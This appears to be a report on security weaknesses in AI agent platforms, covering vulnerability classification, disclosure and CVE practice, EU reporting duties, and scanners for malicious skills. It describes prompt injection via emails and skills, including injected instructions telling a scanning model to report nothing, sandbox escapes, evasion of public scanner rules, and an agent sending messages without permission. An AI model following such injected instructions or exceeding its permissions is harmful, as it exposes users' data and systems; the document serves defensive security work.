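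The standard catalogue of weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), may not help judge reports about agent platforms if those platforms fail in entirely new ways. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) of York University in Canada tested the catalogue on OpenClaw. They started with more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 GitHub issues labelled as security-related. They kept the 162 posts and 180 issues that described a concrete concern and assigned CWE classes to each, producing 521 labels of 59 types.

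| Group of weaknesses | Share of labels | Most frequent CWE class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | 35.3% | Improper access control |
| Exposure | 18.4% | Exposure of sensitive information |
| Injection | 16.7% | Improper input validation |
| Execution | 11.7% | Code from an untrusted source |
| Secrets, network, resources and monitoring | 17.9% | Varies |

The researchers did not check whether anyone could exploit the reported weaknesses, so these are not confirmed vulnerabilities. One report could also receive several labels. One Reddit user complained that OpenClaw sent Discord and Instagram messages without permission. This could have been a missing access check, a setting the user misunderstood or a model exceeding its instructions, and the post is too short to tell which. Another post described an agent that repeated a failing task for six hours and used about two million tokens. No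 attacker was involved, so the loop would count as a vulnerability only if an outsider could trigger it.

The CWE classes fit faults in the code around the model fairly well. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security research company Trail of Bits, also supports this. The company's researchers attacked several browsers with built-in agents and found flaws that behaved like cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery, two old types of attack in which one website misuses a person's access to another. Web developers already know defences against both.

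CWE fits the model itself less well. "Improper input validation" implies that the programmer should have checked the input, but no check can reliably separate a malicious instruction in an email from its legitimate content. Akhond and colleagues therefore supplemented CWE with a taxonomy from the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which covers failures of AI systems. They also described six agent-specific mechanisms, such as a model using a more powerful tool than the request needs, or third-party skills inheriting the agent's privileges. These additions describe how a weakness spreads through an agent, but assessors still have to compare the weakness with a security policy to determine whether the vendor promised to prevent it.

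### What follows from the verdict

The verdict can affect whether a flaw gets an identifier, the researcher gets a bounty, the vendor publishes an advisory and users receive a warning. These outcomes do not always go together. OpenAI, for example, paid for the report about Docker's service without requesting a CVE.

A vendor can also fix a problem while denying that it was a vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes a flaw in a Cursor feature that gives the agent a separate copy of the project. While preparing the copy, Cursor ran a setup command from the project before asking whether the user trusted the project. Manifold Security reported the flaw on 20 July 2026. Three days later, Cursor released a version that asked first. Six days after that, Cursor closed the report as "informative", meaning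 the flaw had no security impact.

According to Manifold, Cursor gave two reasons: the user had to clone or open a malicious repository, and the report did not show a bypass of workspace trust. Manifold replied that cloning repositories is what people use the product for. An earlier Cursor flaw, CVE-2025-64109, had the same precondition and a severity score of 8.8. Cursor's second reason is hard to reconcile with its fix, which moved the setup command behind the trust prompt. Manifold also said the command still ran outside the sandbox in current versions, even when the user had turned the sandbox on.

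Cursor published no advisory and did not list the new version in its July changelog. Many companies use scanners that compare installed software with public vulnerability records. These scanners cannot warn about a flaw that has no record, so someone who delayed the update would not learn that it was urgent. Under the CVE rules, a CNA should disclose a vulnerability and assign it an identifier if people outside the vendor need to act, which seems to describe this case.

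Assigning CVEs too freely also causes problems. If every successful prompt injection received one, scanners would flag every version of every agent platform, and no update would clear the warning. Vendors can handle such risks better by documenting them clearly. When a newer version fixes a specific fault, users can act on a CVE, and a low severity score can show that the attack is difficult.

Researchers can still seek a CVE identifier if a vendor refuses to assign one. A vendor that is a CNA usually gets the first chance to assign it. But if the flaw is public and that CNA declines or does not answer within 72 hours, an organisation higher in the CVE programme, called a Root, must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root decides that one does, it has another CNA assign the identifier. The programme also allows identifiers to be assigned before a fix is available, so the open flaws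 in VS Code and Codex could receive them.

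## How coordinated disclosure works for agent platforms

Assigning a CVE identifier is one step in coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a weakness reports it privately to whoever can fix it, and publishes the details after a fix or an agreed period. If this works, users can install an update by the time attackers learn about the flaw.

### From private report to public advisory

The process usually has eight steps, though the last four can overlap or change order.

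| Step | Who acts | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private report | Finder | Sends the vendor the affected version, the settings used and a demonstration |
| Triage | Vendor | Decides whether the report is in scope, whether it repeats an earlier one and how urgent it is |
| Reproduction | Vendor | Repeats the demonstration and looks for the cause |
| Fix | Vendor | Changes the product and checks whether related products need the same change |
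| Identifier | CVE Numbering Authority, often the vendor itself | Reserves a CVE number, which stays without public details until publication |
| Advisory | Vendor | Names the flaw, the affected versions and the fixed version |
| User update | Users and their employers | Install the fixed version and replace any exposed credentials |
| Publication | Finder | Explains the flaw and how to recognise it |

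The finder may be an academic, an employee of a security company or a user who noticed something odd. The vendor is whoever maintains the product, which for an open-source tool may be a few volunteers. A coordinator is an organisation that helps when a finder cannot reach the vendor, or when several vendors have to act together. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.

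Two international standards describe the vendor's side of coordinated disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives vulnerability reports and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the steps in between, when the vendor investigates the report and develops a fix. Neither standard sets a fixed deadline for vendors.

Finders and coordinators set the disclosure deadlines. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. The agreed period of secrecy is called an embargo, and its end date gives a slow vendor a reason to act.

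### Full disclosure and silent fixes

Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw without first giving the vendor time to fix it. Its supporters argue that secrecy mainly protects the vendor's reputation, and that users cannot defend themselves against a risk they don't know about. The Cline case supports part of this argument, because the maintainers did not act on Adnan Khan's private report for 39 days, until he published it.

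Khan had reported privately before publishing, so this was a coordinated disclosure, but the vendor did not respond. The case also shows the risk of publishing, since the unauthorised release of Cline followed eight days later. It is unclear whether publication helped the intruder, because the token may have leaked earlier.

A silent fix is one that the vendor releases without telling users that it matters for security. Vendors argue that an advisory shows attackers where to look when they compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Users with automatic updates are safe either way, but many companies test updates before installing them and read the release notes to decide which ones are urgent.

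Anthropic fixed Plugin4Shell, the flaw that let a plugin's owner get around version pinning, in Claude Code 2.1.179. Digital Matters found that the release had nine notes, on issues such as dropped connections and scrolling, and that none mentioned the pin. Leaving it out was reasonable in June 2026, because three other agents still had the same flaw and a clear note would have revealed it.

That reason no longer applied once AIR published its findings on 17 September. The Hacker News reported the next day that no vendor had issued an advisory and that the flaw had no CVE identifier. Digital Matters found no advisory on the vendor pages it checked on 27 September. A vendor can keep quiet during an embargo and still publish an advisory when it ends, and Anthropic had no obvious reason not to publish one.

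OpenAI did list its fix in the changelog, as "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts". A reader who knows Git could work out what had changed, but OpenAI did not state in the title that the earlier behaviour was dangerous. The fix also shows how hard it is to keep an embargo on open-source software. AIR verified the Codex fix 36 days before publication, and anyone who studied the new code in that time could have looked for the same mistake in Copilot.

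### Results that vary between runs

A vendor can usually reproduce a vulnerability in ordinary software by repeating the finder's steps. This may fail with an agent, as it did with the GitPwned report on Codex, because the model can refuse an injected instruction on one run and follow it on the next.

A reviewer can easily miss a real flaw if the attack works only intermittently. Suppose an attack works in 10% of runs, and each run is independent. The chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is then 0.9 to the power *n*, which is still 35% after ten attempts. A reviewer would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once.

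A finder can help by stating the model, the permission mode, the number of attempts and the number of successes. It helps even more to show separately what the product allows once the model follows the attacker's instructions, because that doesn't vary between attempts.

A limited number of test runs can't prove that a fix consisting only of more training always works. If 100 runs produce no successful attack, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. A fix in ordinary code is easier to verify. For Plugin4Shell, a tester can check whether the agent stops when the installed commit differs from the pinned one, and the result does not depend on the model.

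### Fixes that users cannot see

A vendor can fix a hosted service for all its users at once. iTnews' *GitHub patches critical 'git push' remote code execution bug* describes a comparable case outside agent platforms. Researchers at the security company Wiz reported on 4 March 2026 that a logged-in user could run code on GitHub's servers. GitHub fixed its website within hours, and its users had nothing to install. Companies that run GitHub's software on their own servers had to wait until 10 March for a patch and then install it themselves.

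GitHub also searched its own logs and concluded that nobody but Wiz had used the flaw. The vendor of an agent that runs on users' computers usually has no such logs, so it may not be able to tell whether anyone exploited a flaw before the fix.

A server-side fix leaves users with no version number to check. If no one outside the vendor needs to act, the CVE rules also do not encourage the vendor to publish a record. Customers may still need to know about the flaw, because their credentials may have leaked before it was fixed.

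Fixes in the model are even harder to describe in an advisory. The vendor may train a new model to resist an attack while users can still select the old one. Some platforms, including OpenClaw, work with models from several companies, so two people with the same version of the software may face different risks. An advisory for such a flaw would have to specify the models, the software versions and how often the attack still works.

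### Components and products that nobody maintains

Someone who finds a flaw in a skill may have no one to report it to who can fix it. The author may have stopped maintaining the skill after publishing it, and the registry can remove the listing but usually cannot repair the skill.

If an attacker has taken over a repository, as in AIR's SkillJacking research, a private report to the listed owner would warn the attacker. The finder should instead contact the registry and the company that hosts the code, because either can remove access without the owner's help.

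The vendor of a discontinued product can be reached but has decided not to fix the vulnerability. It can still publish an advisory saying that no fix is coming and users should uninstall the product. The CVE programme accepts records for unsupported products and has a tag for them, so a company's scanner could identify computers that still have the software.

### One flaw, four vendors

Coordination is hardest when several vendors have the same flaw and fix it at different speeds. Each public fix may reveal the flaw in products that are still unpatched. AIR found Plugin4Shell in May 2026, reported it to the vendors in June and published on 17 September.

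| Agent | What the vendor did | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Anthropic released version 2.1.179 on 16 June and confirmed the fix to AIR the next day | Fixed |
| Codex | OpenAI released version 0.146.0, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August | Fixed |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had announced no fix when AIR published | No fix in the changelog on 27 September |
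| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch a product it was retiring | No fix planned |

The dates and the later check come from Digital Matters, a small technology site that compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages. It found that Google had moved consumer users from Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI in June. Google advises the remaining users to move to Antigravity too. Help Net Security describes Antigravity as having no plugin pinning, so moving removes the faulty check but does not let users keep a plugin at a version they have reviewed.

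AIR points out that no marketplace could fully solve the problem for the vendors, because each agent resolves the pin itself. Users therefore depended on separate decisions by four vendors.

On balance, AIR's decision to publish while Copilot was still vulnerable seems justified, since the changes to Codex were already public. The vendors had between 79 and 108 days, depending on when AIR sent its reports, which is far longer than CERT/CC's default and close to Project Zero's. After 4 August, there was no point in waiting for a Gemini CLI fix. Copilot users could also act on the information, for example by limiting who may add plugin sources. However, attackers received the same explanation, and Copilot users had no update to install.

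A coordinator such as CERT/CC could have given the vendors one deadline and arranged for CVE identifiers. Under the CVE rules, each agent would normally need its own identifier, because the vendors had made the same mistake in separate code and could fix it independently. A company could then have used an ordinary scanner to find all four products, instead of having to learn about the flaw from AIR or the press.

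Several people can also find the same flaw independently. GitHub fixed the false address bar in Copilot before Forever Security had filed a report, and Anthropic received reports from Forever and Noma Security a day apart that may have described the same flaw. An attacker may also find a flaw while it is under embargo, so a long embargo protects users less than it seems to.

### Time from report to fix

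Public dates allow a few intervals, which come with some uncertainty:

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code execution on GitHub's own servers | 4 March 2026 | 4 March | Hours |
| The same flaw on customers' servers | 4 March | 10 March | 6 days |
| Plugin4Shell in Claude Code | June | 16 June | At most 15 days |
| Hidden command in Cursor's browser | 10 September | 1 October | 21 days |
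| Plugin4Shell in Codex | June | By 12 August | At most 72 days |
| Local files exposed by Codex's browser | 27 July | Not by 29 October | More than 94 days |

Plugin4Shell is the fairest comparison because Anthropic and OpenAI had to make nearly the same change, which Constantin describes as a single line of code. If OpenAI did take much longer, it was probably not because the fix was difficult. OpenAI may have ranked the report lower, or it may have released the fix well before AIR verified it.

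Six intervals are too few to rank the vendors, and finders are more likely to publish dates when a vendor has been very fast or slow. A good response also takes more than speed. Cursor fixed the browser flaw in three weeks but never replied to Forever, according to Help Net Security. Gemini CLI's allowlist needed a second repair after the first left a gap.

These intervals also don't measure users' full exposure, which lasts until they install the update. Companies that rely on CVE records can take longer to update. The record for Gemini CLI's pipeline flaw, for example, appeared two months after Google's advisory.

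### Reports and CVEs in the Black Hat Asia survey

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman provide the broadest comparison of reports with CVEs. They work for Palo Alto Networks, a company that sells security products, and their talk at Black Hat Asia 2026 covered flaws they had reported in 22 coding agents and related tools. Their tables divide the reports into three classes:

| Class | Reports | CVEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
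| Command injection, which gets a command past the approval rules | 26 | 7 |
| File-system flaws, which let an agent reach protected files | 43 | 9 |
| Sandbox escapes | 13 | 1 |
| Sum of the three classes | 82 | 17 |

The talk's conclusions give slightly different totals of "81+" reports and 18 CVEs. The difference in reports seems to be a slip, because the products in the file-system table add up to 42 instead of 43. Correcting this brings the total for the three classes to 81. The researchers say they stopped counting there, which explains the plus sign. The tables account for only 17 of the 18 CVEs. The last one may belong to a report they did not count, but the slides don't show whether it does.

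Adding up each product across the three classes shows a large difference between vendors:

| Product | Reports | CVEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 14 | 3 |
| Cursor | 13 | 3 |
| Codex | 10 | 0 |
| Kiro, from AWS | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 6 | 0 |
| Antigravity | 5 | 0 |
| The other 16 products together | 24 | 11 |

About one in ten reports on the six most-reported products received a CVE, compared with nearly half of the reports on the other products. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman say most large vendors fixed flaws quickly but were slow to assign identifiers, which fits these numbers.

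Ten of the 17 CVEs were also still reserved, so the public could not yet read them. At the time of the talk, a search of the CVE records would have found seven entries for 81 reports, and none for Codex.

A report without a CVE may not be a hidden vulnerability, since the vendor may have rejected it, or one identifier can cover several reports with the same cause. The researchers acknowledge that vendors disagree about how serious it is when injected text can start a program. But they describe many more fixes and acknowledgements than CVEs, so at least some vendors changed their products without creating a public record.

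Even a published CVE can leave out earlier repairs, such as the patches that eSecurity Planet says Anthropic released before it assigned CVE-2026-54316.

### OpenClaw's 470 advisories

OpenClaw's public record is at the other extreme. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines 470 advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the next 12 days, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first group, and the remaining 247 came in March and April.

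| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories |
| --- | --- |
| Gateway, which connects the other parts and checks who may use them | 121 |
| Connections to messaging services | 119 |
| Rules for approving commands | 77 |
| Code that passes the model's requests to tools | 69 |
| Container that confines tools | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | 28 |
| Text that the model reads | 11 |
| Other parts | 6 |

A GitHub advisory does not need a CVE, so OpenClaw's advisory count is not comparable with Codex's count of zero CVEs in the Black Hat Asia survey. The difference does not show that OpenClaw is far less secure. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) cites public trackers that listed just over 100 OpenClaw advisories and just over 10 CVEs by April, and notes that other organisations reported larger totals under different counting rules. OpenClaw's figure for the same month could therefore be about 10, 100 or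 470, depending on the source.

The total also depends on how maintainers group flaws into advisories. Suwansathit and colleagues trace the 119 messaging advisories to one recurring mistake. OpenClaw identified trusted senders by details they could change, such as display names, and repeated this in separate code for 15 messaging services. The 77 advisories about command approval also share a cause, which is that OpenClaw evaluated commands by their text. If the maintainers had published one advisory for each underlying mistake, the list would have been much shorter for the same code.

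Listing flaws in separate advisories can make a product look safer than it is. Suwansathit and colleagues show that three flaws, each rated moderate or high, could be combined to run commands on the host without logging in, which none of the ratings accounted for. Fixing each flaw where it occurred also left the general design unchanged, so each part of the program still determined separately whom to trust.

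A high count of published vulnerabilities is good evidence that people are looking for flaws and that the project publishes what they find. It is weaker evidence of how the product compares with others, because few of them have had as much scrutiny.

The contents of the advisories are more informative than their number. Suwansathit and colleagues report 7 critical and 47 high-severity advisories for the gateway alone, a serious record for the part that controls access to everything else, even if researchers examined it unusually closely. The speed of the fixes and whether the same mistake recurs would also be better measures of the maintainers' performance than the total number of advisories.

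A low count is harder to interpret, because a product may have few advisories if it has few flaws, if few people have examined it or if its vendor doesn't publish them. In the Black Hat Asia survey, every type of flaw appeared in several agents, and Ashkenazi and Tsukerman conclude that an agent with few CVEs probably still has vulnerabilities. Their Codex results support this, since ten reports produced no CVE. A low count would be reassuring only if many outsiders had examined the product and its vendor reliably published advisories.

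### Bounties and the cost of triage

A bounty pays the person who finds a vulnerability, but it does not oblige the vendor to tell users about it. After the Comment and Control research, vendors paid bounties without publishing advisories, so projects that had pinned an affected version had no official notice to update.

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman received about $50,000 from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor. Their tables list 48 reports on those companies' products, so the average was roughly $1,000 per report, although some probably earned nothing. GitHub's programme can pay $30,000 or more for a single report, according to iTnews. The flaws differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap suggests that finding weaknesses in agents pays modestly unless the finder also sells security products or gains publicity.

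Each programme also sets its own scope. Google launched a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. It pays for reports of attacks that make an AI product take harmful actions or leak a user's data, but not for jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce forbidden text in their own session. A finder is therefore more likely to be paid for showing that an attack causes an unauthorised action than for reporting only the prompt used.

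Whatever the scope, someone has to read every report. That work has increased because language models can write convincing descriptions of flaws that don't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, estimated in July 2025 that about a fifth of the reports the project had received that year were worthless AI-generated text and that only about 5% described real vulnerabilities. The project ended its bug bounty in January 2026 to remove the incentive to send worthless reports.

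AI tools also help people who check their results. The Wiz researchers who found the GitHub flaw used a tool server to connect a model to their reverse-engineering software, and iTnews reports that this made it feasible to do the work quickly. A rule against AI-assisted reports would have excluded their report.

The difference is whether someone verifies the result before sending it. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with ordinary automated scanners. They wrote detection rules based on 229 OpenClaw advisories and tested them on 217 later ones. The share of known flaws detected rose from 21.7% to 66.8% with one scanner and from 13.8% to 75.1% with another. But when they scanned current code, the rules raised so many false alarms that the results needed a lot of manual checking.

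If finders sent all those alarms to the maintainers, people who may already be overloaded would have to check them. OpenClaw was receiving more than 12 advisories a day in late February, and Li, Shu and colleagues say it had no security response team in early 2026. Vendors can reasonably require a working demonstration against a current version. But for agents, they should accept a demonstration that starts after the model has followed the attacker's instructions, or they will reject reports of real flaws along with invented ones.

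### Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Vendors have largely chosen whether to tell anyone about a flaw. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, makes some reports compulsory from 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. Most of its other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

Manufacturers have to report two kinds of event. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning that there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it without the system owner's permission. The other is a severe incident that affects the security of the product. The deadlines run from the time the manufacturer becomes aware of the event:

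| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

The manufacturer sends these through a single platform to a national computer-security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

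Most of the flaws in this section would not trigger the duty, because researchers found them and no one has shown that attackers used them. Plugin4Shell, for example, would not need a report on the published evidence. A case like the Amazon Q extension probably would if it happened now, since an attacker put malicious code into a product that users installed. The law therefore does little about silent fixes for unexploited flaws.

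That should change in December 2027. Manufacturers will then need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, and they will have to publish information about vulnerabilities once a fix is available. They may delay publication in justified cases to give users time to update. Under those rules, an update like Claude Code 2.1.179 would eventually need a public explanation.

The Act does not cover part of the agent supply chain. It applies to software supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so a company that sells a coding agent for users to install is a manufacturer. It also covers a remote service if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it to work, but generally not an independent online service. Someone who publishes a free skill as a hobby has no reporting duty. Organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial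 use, which might include OpenClaw's foundation, have lighter duties than manufacturers.

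## Checking tools before they are installed

People who write free skills have few legal duties, and registries do little review, so much of the checking falls to the person or company that installs a component.

An audit of composition identifies each component of an agent platform, along with its source, version and permissions. It has to come before any search for malicious content, because a security team can't examine a skill it doesn't know about.

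### What an inventory has to record

An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) lists packages, their versions and the dependencies between them. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) explains why this is not enough for an agent. If an agent imports a browser library, an SBOM would list the library but not show whether the agent can send an email without anyone's approval.

An inventory of an agent platform needs at least these additional fields:

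| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool descriptions | The full text and its hash | The model reads them on connection, and a server can change them |
| Skill text | SKILL.md, the files it refers to and any outside links | Most skills contain no code |
| Hooks | The command, its trigger and whether it runs in the sandbox | The runtime executes hooks without a decision by the model |
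| Remote endpoints | The address, the operator and the data the agent sends | The operator can replace the program without a new version number |
| Granted permissions | Files, commands, destinations, credentials and approval rules | They limit the damage a bad component can do |
| Model version | The provider and the exact model | Some models follow injected instructions far more often than others |

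The inventory should also show how the parts connect, because a simple list would show the weather service and file tool from the earlier example as two harmless entries. *AgentFlow* (2026) proposes recording which agents can call which tools, which tools can reach which resources, and which checks protect the most consequential actions.

Comparing two versions of an inventory can reveal a change that nobody reviewed. Dutta and Moharir described 13 open-source agents in their format and made 33 changes to the descriptions, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their program identified the type of every change, but the test was easy because all the changes were in fields that the program compares. The comparison would miss a remote server that changed only its behaviour, as would a saved hash of the tool descriptions.

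### Whether existing formats are enough

Dutta and Moharir argue that existing bills of materials are structurally incomplete for agents. They compared software bills of materials (SBOMs) with two newer types, AI-BOMs and ML-BOMs, which add information about models and their training. Of 16 capabilities, they credited SBOMs with 1, AI-BOMs with 1.5, ML-BOMs with 2 and their own format with 14.

The scores are weak evidence, because Dutta and Moharir chose the capabilities and did the scoring themselves. Their list includes approval rules and credential scope, which SBOMs were never meant to cover. Reviewers need to see a component and its permissions together, which is an argument against keeping permissions in a separate configuration record. *MCP Pitfall Lab* makes a similar case for tool servers, whose descriptions and parameters directly affect what an agent does.

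The two main SBOM formats already cover part of this. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software-security non-profit, and version 1.7 can describe services and machine-learning models as well as software, according to Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, has a profile for the components and dependencies of AI systems. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how developers extended SPDX for this purpose.

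Support for agents is less settled. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* proposes extending both formats to cover an agent's tools and capabilities, but OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX* is still marked as work in progress. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) defines a CycloneDX-compatible list of skills with their hashes, declared permissions and known vulnerabilities. The security company Mend.io sells a product that, according to *The AI Bill of Materials Report*, finds agents, prompts and tool servers in a company's code and exports the list in either format. OWASP announced that CycloneDX 2.0 would be released in autumn 2026 and would cover threats and data handling more broadly.

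A company can therefore put most of the fields in the table into a standard file, but another company's software may interpret the agent-specific ones differently. Filling in the fields is harder than defining them, as Jia and colleagues found when they tested SBOM programs on skills. Declared permissions are only the author's claim about what the component needs.

### Three ways to examine a component

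The oldest method is to search the files with fixed rules, such as one that flags code that downloads and runs a program. This is fast and gives the same result every time. But it cannot determine why a skill does something, and it misses harmful instructions worded in ways the rule writers did not anticipate.

A language model can read a skill's instructions and compare what the skill claims to do with what its text and scripts would do. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Tencent, describe the company's scanner of this type, AI-Infra-Guard. They report that the main weakness of such scanners is over-reporting, so a large part of each prompt tells the model what not to report.

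A scanner's accuracy also depends on the model it uses, so an accuracy figure applies only to the model tested. Tencent ran the same scanner with nine models on its own benchmark. The scanner caught at least 94% of the bad skills with every model, but the share of harmless skills it wrongly flagged ranged from 1.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.7% with GPT 5.5.

A malicious skill may contain a prompt injection aimed at the model that reads it, such as an instruction to report nothing. Tencent instructs its model to treat everything in the files as data, but a model may not follow that instruction reliably. Ordinary code provides firmer protection by stopping the scanner from reading outside the skill's folder or running the skill.

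The third method is to run the component in isolation with fake credentials, as Liu, Chen and colleagues did to confirm that skills were malicious. This can reveal behaviour that is hard to see in the text, but only if it occurs during the test.

Testing a remote tool server is similar, except that the tester usually can't see its code. Tencent's scanner sends such servers test requests and judges only the responses. If it sends a malicious database query, for example, a response containing the database's contents is evidence of a vulnerability. A dishonest operator who recognised a tester could still make the server behave well during the test.

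All three methods examine a component at one moment, so they miss later changes like the one in AIR's brand-landingpage test.

### Why scanners disagree

ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill registry, runs several scanners on each skill. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 public skills, collected on 31 May 2026. The last column shows how many skills each scanner had flagged among the 206 that the registry judged malicious.

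| Scanner | What it examines | All skills flagged | Malicious verdicts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, with about 70 antivirus and reputation services | 7.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | Dangerous patterns in code and text | 6.6% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities, partly with a language model | 48.7% | 6.8% |

Of the skills, 52.8% were flagged by at least one of the three scanners, but only 0.69% were flagged by all three. Among the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both.

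Some of this disagreement arises because SkillSpector flagged nearly half the registry. It produced 91% of the flags on skills that only one scanner flagged. Even if it had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, the overlap would have been only 16%. VirusTotal and the static analysis are a better comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills. Together they flagged 9,073 skills, but both flagged only 586 of them, or 6.5%.

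Scanners disagree mainly because they look for different things. One skill copied the user's meeting notes to local files through an existing login. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but the registry judged it clean because the skill openly described what it did. It contained no malware for an antivirus program to find. Conversely, SkillSpector may miss malware in a bundled file if the skill's instructions look normal.

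Of the 206 skills the registry judged malicious, 50 had not been flagged by any scanner. The registry judged those 50 on other information, such as a skill's origin and moderation history. Its malicious verdicts also covered more than attacks on the user. One skill with that verdict openly promoted ways to get past CAPTCHAs and bot detection, which might not harm the person who installed it.

These verdicts are not a reliable standard for judging the scanners, because the registry's automated review produced them, almost always with GPT-5.5, and Koc and colleagues have not yet published human labels. The study therefore shows how often the scanners agree but not which one is right. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, although the results do not make SkillSpector look like a good malware detector. The figures support their conclusion that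 a registry should not let any single scanner decide whether to allow a skill.

### SkillGate

Having a model read every file in full is slow and expensive. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost by first searching each skill for 530 suspicious patterns. If the program finds none, it lets the skill through. Otherwise, it sends the matching passages, with 500 characters of context on each side, to GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, which judges whether the skill is malicious.

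The researchers tested SkillGate on 1,500 real harmless skills and 150 malicious ones that people wrote for a benchmark. They also tested its two parts separately. In the table, recall is the share of malicious skills a method catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills it wrongly flags.

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Calls to the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
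| Rules only | 90.0% | 27.1% | 0 |
| Model reads every file in full | 80.4% | 1.8% | 1,650 |
| SkillGate | 76.9% | 1.1% | 540 |

SkillGate sent the model 77% less text than a full reading of every file would. It took about 0.8 seconds per skill on average, or 2.2 seconds when it needed the model. It raised 389 fewer false alarms than the rules alone but missed 20 more malicious skills.

Its results also varied between runs. In three runs on the same files, it wrongly flagged 7, 24 and 20 harmless skills. Yang, Fu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model during the three weeks of testing.

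A better model would not have caught 15 of the 150 malicious skills, because the rules missed them and the model never saw them. The test also assumed that attackers did not know SkillGate was in use and had not studied its rules. Since the rules are public, a real attacker could reword a skill until no rule matched. The 76.9% recall was measured on one set of known attacks, and recall could be much lower against someone trying to avoid detection.

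### Auditing the runtime with ClawAudit

A harmless skill can still cause damage if the runtime handles it badly, for example by running its setup hook before checking permissions. Scanning the skill would not reveal the fault, because it is in the runtime. Zhang and colleagues built ClawAudit to look for such faults in the source code of agent runtimes.

ClawAudit adds 47 rules to Semgrep and 30 to CodeQL, two existing code scanners. Semgrep mainly matches patterns in code, while CodeQL can also follow relationships between parts of a program. In the test described in the previous section, the added rules raised the share of known flaws found to about two-thirds with Semgrep and three-quarters with CodeQL.

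The standard rules did poorly because they were written mostly for web applications. Semgrep's rules found none of the 15 flaws in the handling of symbolic links, while ClawAudit's found 13. But the scoring was generous, because a flaw counted as found if a rule flagged anything in a file that the fix had changed, even the wrong line.

The rules were much less useful on OpenClaw's current code, where they produced 3,473 findings with Semgrep and 3,756 with CodeQL. Zhang and colleagues checked 25 findings from each tool by hand. In each sample, only 3 (12%) were correct, meaning that the code matched the pattern the rule described, whether or not anyone could exploit it.

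The six correct findings came from six narrow rules, while the rules that produced the most findings produced no correct ones in the sample. Because the researchers spread the sample across different rules, the share of correct findings in the full set could be well below 12%. A maintainer would do better to start with the narrow rules than to work through all the findings.

Flaws caused by an omission are hard to detect, even with good rules. A denylist that is missing a dangerous command looks the same in code as a complete one. ClawAudit found at most half of such flaws.

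### What an alert is worth

Most of a scanner's alerts can be false even when its accuracy figures are good, because malicious components are rare. In a hypothetical registry of 10,000 skills, 100 are malicious. A scanner that catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the others would raise 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones.

The scanner correctly flags 90 malicious skills, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones (5%). Only about 15% of its 585 alerts are therefore correct. At ten minutes per alert, a person would need 97.5 hours to review them all.

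A clean result is more informative, because it lowers the chance that a skill is malicious from 1% before the scan to about 0.1%. Of the 9,415 skills that the scanner passes, 10 are malicious.

Suppose the registry adds a second check with the same accuracy, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. It can then flag a skill when both checks do, or when either one does:

| Rule for raising an alert | Alerts | Correct alerts | Share correct | Malicious skills missed |
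| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One scanner | 585 | 90 | 15% | 10 |
| Both checks flag the skill | 106 | 81 | 77% | 19 |
| Either check flags the skill | 1,064 | 99 | 9% | 1 |

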